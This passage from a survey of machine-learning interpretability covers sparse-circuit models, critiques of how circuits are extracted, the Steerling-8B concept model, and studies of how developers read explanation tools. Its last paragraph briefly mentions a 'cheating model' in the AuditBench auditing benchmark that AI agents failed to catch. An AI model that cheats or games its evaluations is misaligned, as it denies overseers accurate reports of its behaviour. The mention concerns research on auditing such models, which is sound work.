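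After each ordinary training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two of the weights 0.8, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.6, the result is 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.6. A zeroed weight can become non-zero again if a later step makes it large enough. Training starts with a dense model and lowers the share of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of the run. The sparsest models end with about one non-zero weight in a thousand.

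To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave each node (a neuron or another single channel in the network) a switch. Turning a node off fixes its activation at its average value. An optimiser then looks for the smallest set of nodes that still performs the task well. For one model, the quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works like this:

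1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head at the end of the text uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
3. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full model made the model much worse at the task.

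An explainable model can help its builders predict its mistakes. Gao and colleagues studied a sparse model's circuit for counting brackets in Python. When a list contains other lists, the model has to close it with two brackets instead of one. The circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so a long list dilutes the average. Two brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that the full model would treat long nested lists as flat ones, and it did. Studying the sparse model also revealed a fault in dense models of similar ability, which made the same mistake but are harder to interpret.

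A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability, partly because graphics processors work fastest on solid blocks of numbers and a sparse model's non-zero weights are scattered. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable. Increasing model size can improve both ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way.

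OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two possible ways to address the inefficiency of training sparse models: finding more efficient training methods, or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. For the second, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. They describe these results as preliminary.

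### Outside tests of sparse models

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories. Drori also found smaller circuits in them than in a dense model, clearly on two tasks and less so on a third. But the extraction method could find circuits that the model did not use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the sensible version with "she" and "he".

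In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with "her". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. Two rules fit those sentences: match the first person's gender, or choose the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Many of the extracted circuits nevertheless failed on almost all such sentences, because the search had found a shortcut, much as the star and moon classifier did.

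Drori set unused nodes to zero and concedes that using their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism concerns how researchers extract circuits and does not show that sparse training fails.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights without choosing a task in advance. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a large text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short Python function that recognises such places. Then they restore the weight only at the places the function identifies and, in a separate test, only at all other places.

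Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0100. If restoring it at the predicted places leaves an increase of 0.0010, the function accounts for 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0095, the other places account for 5%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 5%, which is 90%. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 75% and the function picks out no more than half of the text. The strictest version of the test requires this to hold reliably on ten new samples of text.

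| Model | Non-zero weights that pass the strictest test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model of stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

A short function can describe when a weight matters. One weight in OpenAI's model, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from". About a quarter of the weights with large effects in the sparse models had a reliable description of this kind. The difference from dense models is clear, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights still have no reliable short description. Some may have roles that these functions cannot express, because the functions mostly depend on a word and its neighbours. The functions also describe when a weight matters and not what it does, so a builder could not use them to predict how changing the weight would affect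 the model's answers.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that builds explainable-by-design models, has applied the idea of named concepts to a much larger language model. Its head, Julius Adebayo, led the earlier experiments in which randomising a network's weights hardly changed some heatmaps. Adebayo (2024) concludes in *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay he updated in March 2026, that explanation tools are unreliable because ordinary training does not constrain how a model organises what it learns.

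According to Guide Labs, Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company built an automated system to label the training text with concepts. Each prediction is a sum of contributions from about 33,000 of these labelled concepts, about 100,000 concepts that the model discovered during training, and a remainder. The discovered concepts include British spelling and the word "you" in six languages. The company says that users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining, and trace any output to the training documents behind it. Suppressing concepts reportedly reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples achieved.

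If these claims hold up, a builder could find the documents behind a fault and suppress the fault while preparing better data. The figures are Guide Labs' own, but the company has published the weights and code, so outsiders can check the figures, as they have for the sparse models.

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B performs within range of models trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data. From this, it is hard to judge how much accuracy the model loses by being explainable, because the quality of the training text also affects performance. A comparison with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text would be a better measure.

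The remainder needs checking too. Koh and colleagues warned that if a model can bypass its concepts, people cannot cleanly change one concept, because the bypass may carry the same information. Adebayo's essay does not report how much of a typical prediction comes from the remainder. Outsiders could measure that share. They could also train a smaller version with random concept names to see how much its performance depends on what the concepts mean.

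## Studies of developers who use explanations

When a developer works from an explanation, its effect on the design depends on how the developer interprets it. Researchers have studied this by interviewing, surveying and observing developers. Interviews can show whether developers use explanations, for what purpose, and what gets in their way, but not whether the resulting models were better, because developers rarely have a version built without explanations for comparison.

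### Checks before release

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The others described how their organisations used explanations of individual predictions. The main readers were the organisations' own engineers, who used the explanations to check models before release. The paper gives no exact count, but in the eight examples it lists, five explanations went to engineers, three to other professionals such as loan officers, and none to the people affected. Companies may therefore use explanations during design more often than academic reviews suggest, although most of these organisations belonged to a non-profit that promotes good practice in AI and may not be typical.

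Much of this use was simply checking whether the most important features made sense. Organisations generally treated subject experts' judgement as correct, and engineers investigated when an explanation differed from it.

One company that analysed videos of drivers learned from heatmaps that its detector of raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. To limit such problems, it trained separate networks to recognise signs that experts considered important, such as yawns and closed eyes, and combined their outputs in a simple model of drowsiness. This new architecture resembles a concept bottleneck model. But the engineers could only judge heatmaps one video at a time, and found no useful way to summarise them over 100 million frames.

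An insurer wanted to use influence functions to show customers which past drivers had most affected their price, but many of the highest scores belonged to the same unusual drivers, whoever the customer was. Such scores don't help customers, though a developer could use them to find odd records in the training data.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. They found that interpretability work starts before there is a model to explain. In finance, builders went through lists of possible inputs with business analysts, and some worked with legal staff to write a document justifying each one. Once builders had a model, they tried it on cases where they knew what it should do, looked at which features mattered most, and compared it with other candidate models. One practitioner learned more from the fifth or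 sixth most important feature than from the top ones, which were usually obvious.

Many developers had tried LIME and SHAP but were uneasy about them. One complained that LIME's results changed with the random seed. Comparing models was among their most frequent tasks, but they had no established method or common tools for it. This is a serious gap, because an explanation used during design should help developers predict how one model will differ from another.

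Explainability can also influence the choice of model before anyone explains a prediction. For *A Conceptual Model for Implementing Explainable AI by Design* (2023), Van den Berg, Kuiper and colleagues interviewed 15 employees of a Dutch bank and a Dutch business lender about four AI systems, then discussed the results with two focus groups. The employees often mentioned the choice of inputs and the type of model. A data engineer would accept a black box only if it performed substantially better, and would still try to use what it had learned to build a simpler model. A risk manager preferred the better-performing model as long as its inputs and outputs made sense.

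A data scientist at the bank said that standard explanation tools would remove an obstacle to choosing XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. An explanation tool can therefore lead a team to choose a more complex model without revealing any fault, which is the opposite of what Rudin recommends. Nobody in the interviews brought up how to evaluate the explanations, though both companies said they would need to look at this soon.

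Developers of vision models do not seem to share a standard procedure either. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners about a scenario in which they had to handle a model's failures before release, and found that the practitioners' methods varied greatly. The researchers recommend a library of best practices, better interfaces and specialised training.

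These figures describe the people interviewed, not developers in general. Hong and colleagues, for instance, started with acquaintances in industry and looked for people with experience of interpretability. Most of the interviews also took place before large language models became common products. Users' enthusiasm is particularly weak evidence that a tool helps. In *Gamut*, a study of an interactive tool for inspecting models, data scientists asked if they could use the tool in their own work. They liked it, but they might have built equally good models without it.

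### The spike at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched developers work as well as interviewing them. They first asked six data scientists about common problems, then built six of those problems into a task based on 1994 US census data, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, as a careless developer might when filling in missing values. The model was then unusually likely to predict a high income for people aged 38.

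Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model. Five used SHAP and six used a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM is an explainable-by-design model that adds up one curve per feature, much like the later pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues.

| Problem | Noticed by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| A model of 1994 incomes may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
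| Age changed to 38 | 4 |
| Two inputs for education with the same information | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |

People can notice the first two problems just by being generally cautious. The other four were faults in the data, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 cases, even though the researchers asked directly about the affected features and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38, could not explain it, and decided that it made sense because the plot showed it so clearly. Others trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

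Every participant used a tool, so the experiment does not show that the tools made anyone worse at finding faults. Participants might have found even fewer faults without the tools.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists with the same data and models. About half saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not significantly more likely to express suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for release as the others did. Across all groups, only 18.3% rated its readiness low.

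Most participants could not say what the plots showed, even though they had a tutorial. Only 5.6% accurately described the scores in the plot for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of plot. About half did not understand the scores at all, and often mistook them for the model's predictions or the true labels. Participants who used the GAM read the plots more accurately than those who used SHAP.

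Participants who had used machine learning for longer, or who read the plots more accurately, considered the model less ready for release. This suggests training could help, but the finding is only a correlation. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), most of the ten practitioners successfully answered questions with a different tool, although they struggled with some underlying ideas, such as how common each class is before the model receives an input. The researchers argue that every such tool should come with a well-designed tutorial.

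### When explanation methods disagree

Two explanation methods can give different answers about the same prediction, even when a developer reads each plot correctly. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Almost all ignored differences in the size of the scores, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. They considered methods to disagree if the top features were different or in a different order, or if a feature had opposite signs.

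Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that are also in the same position. Suppose that for a refused loan, LIME lists income, debt and age as the top three features, while SHAP lists income, age and postcode. The feature agreement is 2/3, because both lists include income and age. The rank agreement is 1/3, because only income is in the same position. The researchers used measures like these to compare six explanation methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement.

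They then showed 24 other data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used a rule that the researchers considered arbitrary, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Conflicting explanations can both be correct when they answer different questions. In the income example that illustrated the impossibility theorem, model B gives the applicant's income a SHAP score of +1, but the gradient is −1. SHAP compares the applicant with someone on a lower income, while the gradient describes the effect of a small raise. Instead of choosing a favourite method, a builder therefore has to decide which question matters for the design and then check the answer by running the model on altered inputs.

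Choosing the more plausible explanation is also unreliable. One interviewee saw bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and said the prediction could be trusted only with the first explanation. Bankruptcy probably should count towards a refusal, but that does not show that the model uses it that way.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting builders control, during training, how much the explanations of a model disagree. Explanations that agree are easier to use, but the model may still be wrong. For example, the usual methods all agree that the wolf classifier with weights (0, 1) relies entirely on snow.

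### Correcting a classifier's reasons

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) measured the models that people produced. Its 77 participants did a small version of a developer's job, though they were not developers and none had programming experience beyond an introductory course. They had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders, starting with 10 labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones.

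A control group of 37 people could only label messages. The other 40 used EluciDebug, a program that also showed how the words in a message and the sizes of the folders led to each prediction. They could add or remove words from the classifier's list and drag a bar to change a word's importance.

The classifier estimates how likely a word is in each folder as

(p + F) / (sum of all p + sum of all F).

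F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages, p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1, and the sums cover every word on the list. Suppose the list has ten words, which occur 40 times in total in the hockey messages, including 4 occurrences of "goalie". The estimate for "goalie" is (1 + 4) / (10 + 40), or 10%. If the ten words also occur 40 times in the baseball messages but "goalie" never does, its estimate for baseball is 1/50, or 2%. The word therefore favours hockey by a factor of 5. If the user drags the word's hockey bar upwards, its p for hockey might rise to 11. The hockey estimate would then be 15/60, or 25%, and the factor would rise to 12.5.

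Participants with EluciDebug could change the data by labelling messages, the inputs by editing the list, and the learning algorithm by adjusting p. They saw the effect immediately, as the expert did when he corrected MYCIN's rules. The table gives averages. F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of the classifier's positive answers that were right with the share of positive cases it found.

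| | Labelling only | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| Gain in F1 per action, in percentage points | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Final F1 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with all words as inputs, using only the labels | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The EluciDebug group scored 52% higher on understanding, mostly because they recognised more of the less obvious words the classifier used. However, they could see a list of important words during the test, so the score partly measures their ability to read it. Most people in both groups failed every question about the effect of folder size.

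Each correction with EluciDebug improved a classifier about twice as much as a label did, and the group using it built better classifiers in the same 30 minutes. But those classifiers used only short lists of words. When the researchers later gave the classifier every word in the labelled messages and used only the labels, the control group, which had seen no explanations, produced the most accurate classifiers in the experiment because it had labelled almost four times as many messages. EluciDebug seems most useful when labels are scarce or expensive.

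The experiment also does not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the controls that came with them. A group that could edit the word list without seeing any explanations might have done nearly as well.

In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) applied the same approach to loan decisions. They designed a program in workshops with 12 people and tested it online with 388, all without technical training. Users could see the reasons for a prediction and change the weights of features they considered unfair. Such a program can help builders learn about faults that only the people affected would notice.

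### Whether developers' tools need user studies

Biecek and Samek object to user studies of developers' tools, and in doing so they assume that developers have the analytical skills to read complex explanations. They also warn against testing a tool on the wrong people, such as medical students when it is meant for expert radiologists. That warning applies to Kulesza and colleagues' participants, but Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists, who are SHAP's intended users.

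A faithful explanation can still lead to a bad design choice if the developer misreads it. The spike at age 38 accurately described the model. A developer who recognised it as a mistake in the data could correct the ages and retrain, but one who took it for a fact about incomes would leave the data alone and might release the model.

The benefit of a tool whose output people read therefore also depends on those people. To measure it, researchers could withhold the tool from a random half of a group of developers and compare the models that each half retrains. This user study would also measure the benefit that Biecek and Samek ask for. Their objection is stronger for methods whose scores go straight into a program, such as one that removes the training examples with the highest influence. Nobody has to interpret those scores, so retraining is a sufficient test.

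AI agents can also overlook what an explanation shows, as they did with the cheating model in *AuditBench*. Even a correct diagnosis may not lead to a good repair. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) scores an agent's diagnoses of faults in vision models separately from its repairs. In one object detector, the agent diagnosed the fault correctly, but its repair had a recovery score of only 0.08, compared with 1.00 in its best cases. In another model, its diagnosis was partly correct, and its repair had a recovery score of 0.94. The scores describe the agent as a whole, so they do not isolate the value of any explanation method. The agent also edited existing weights instead of choosing how to train a new model.
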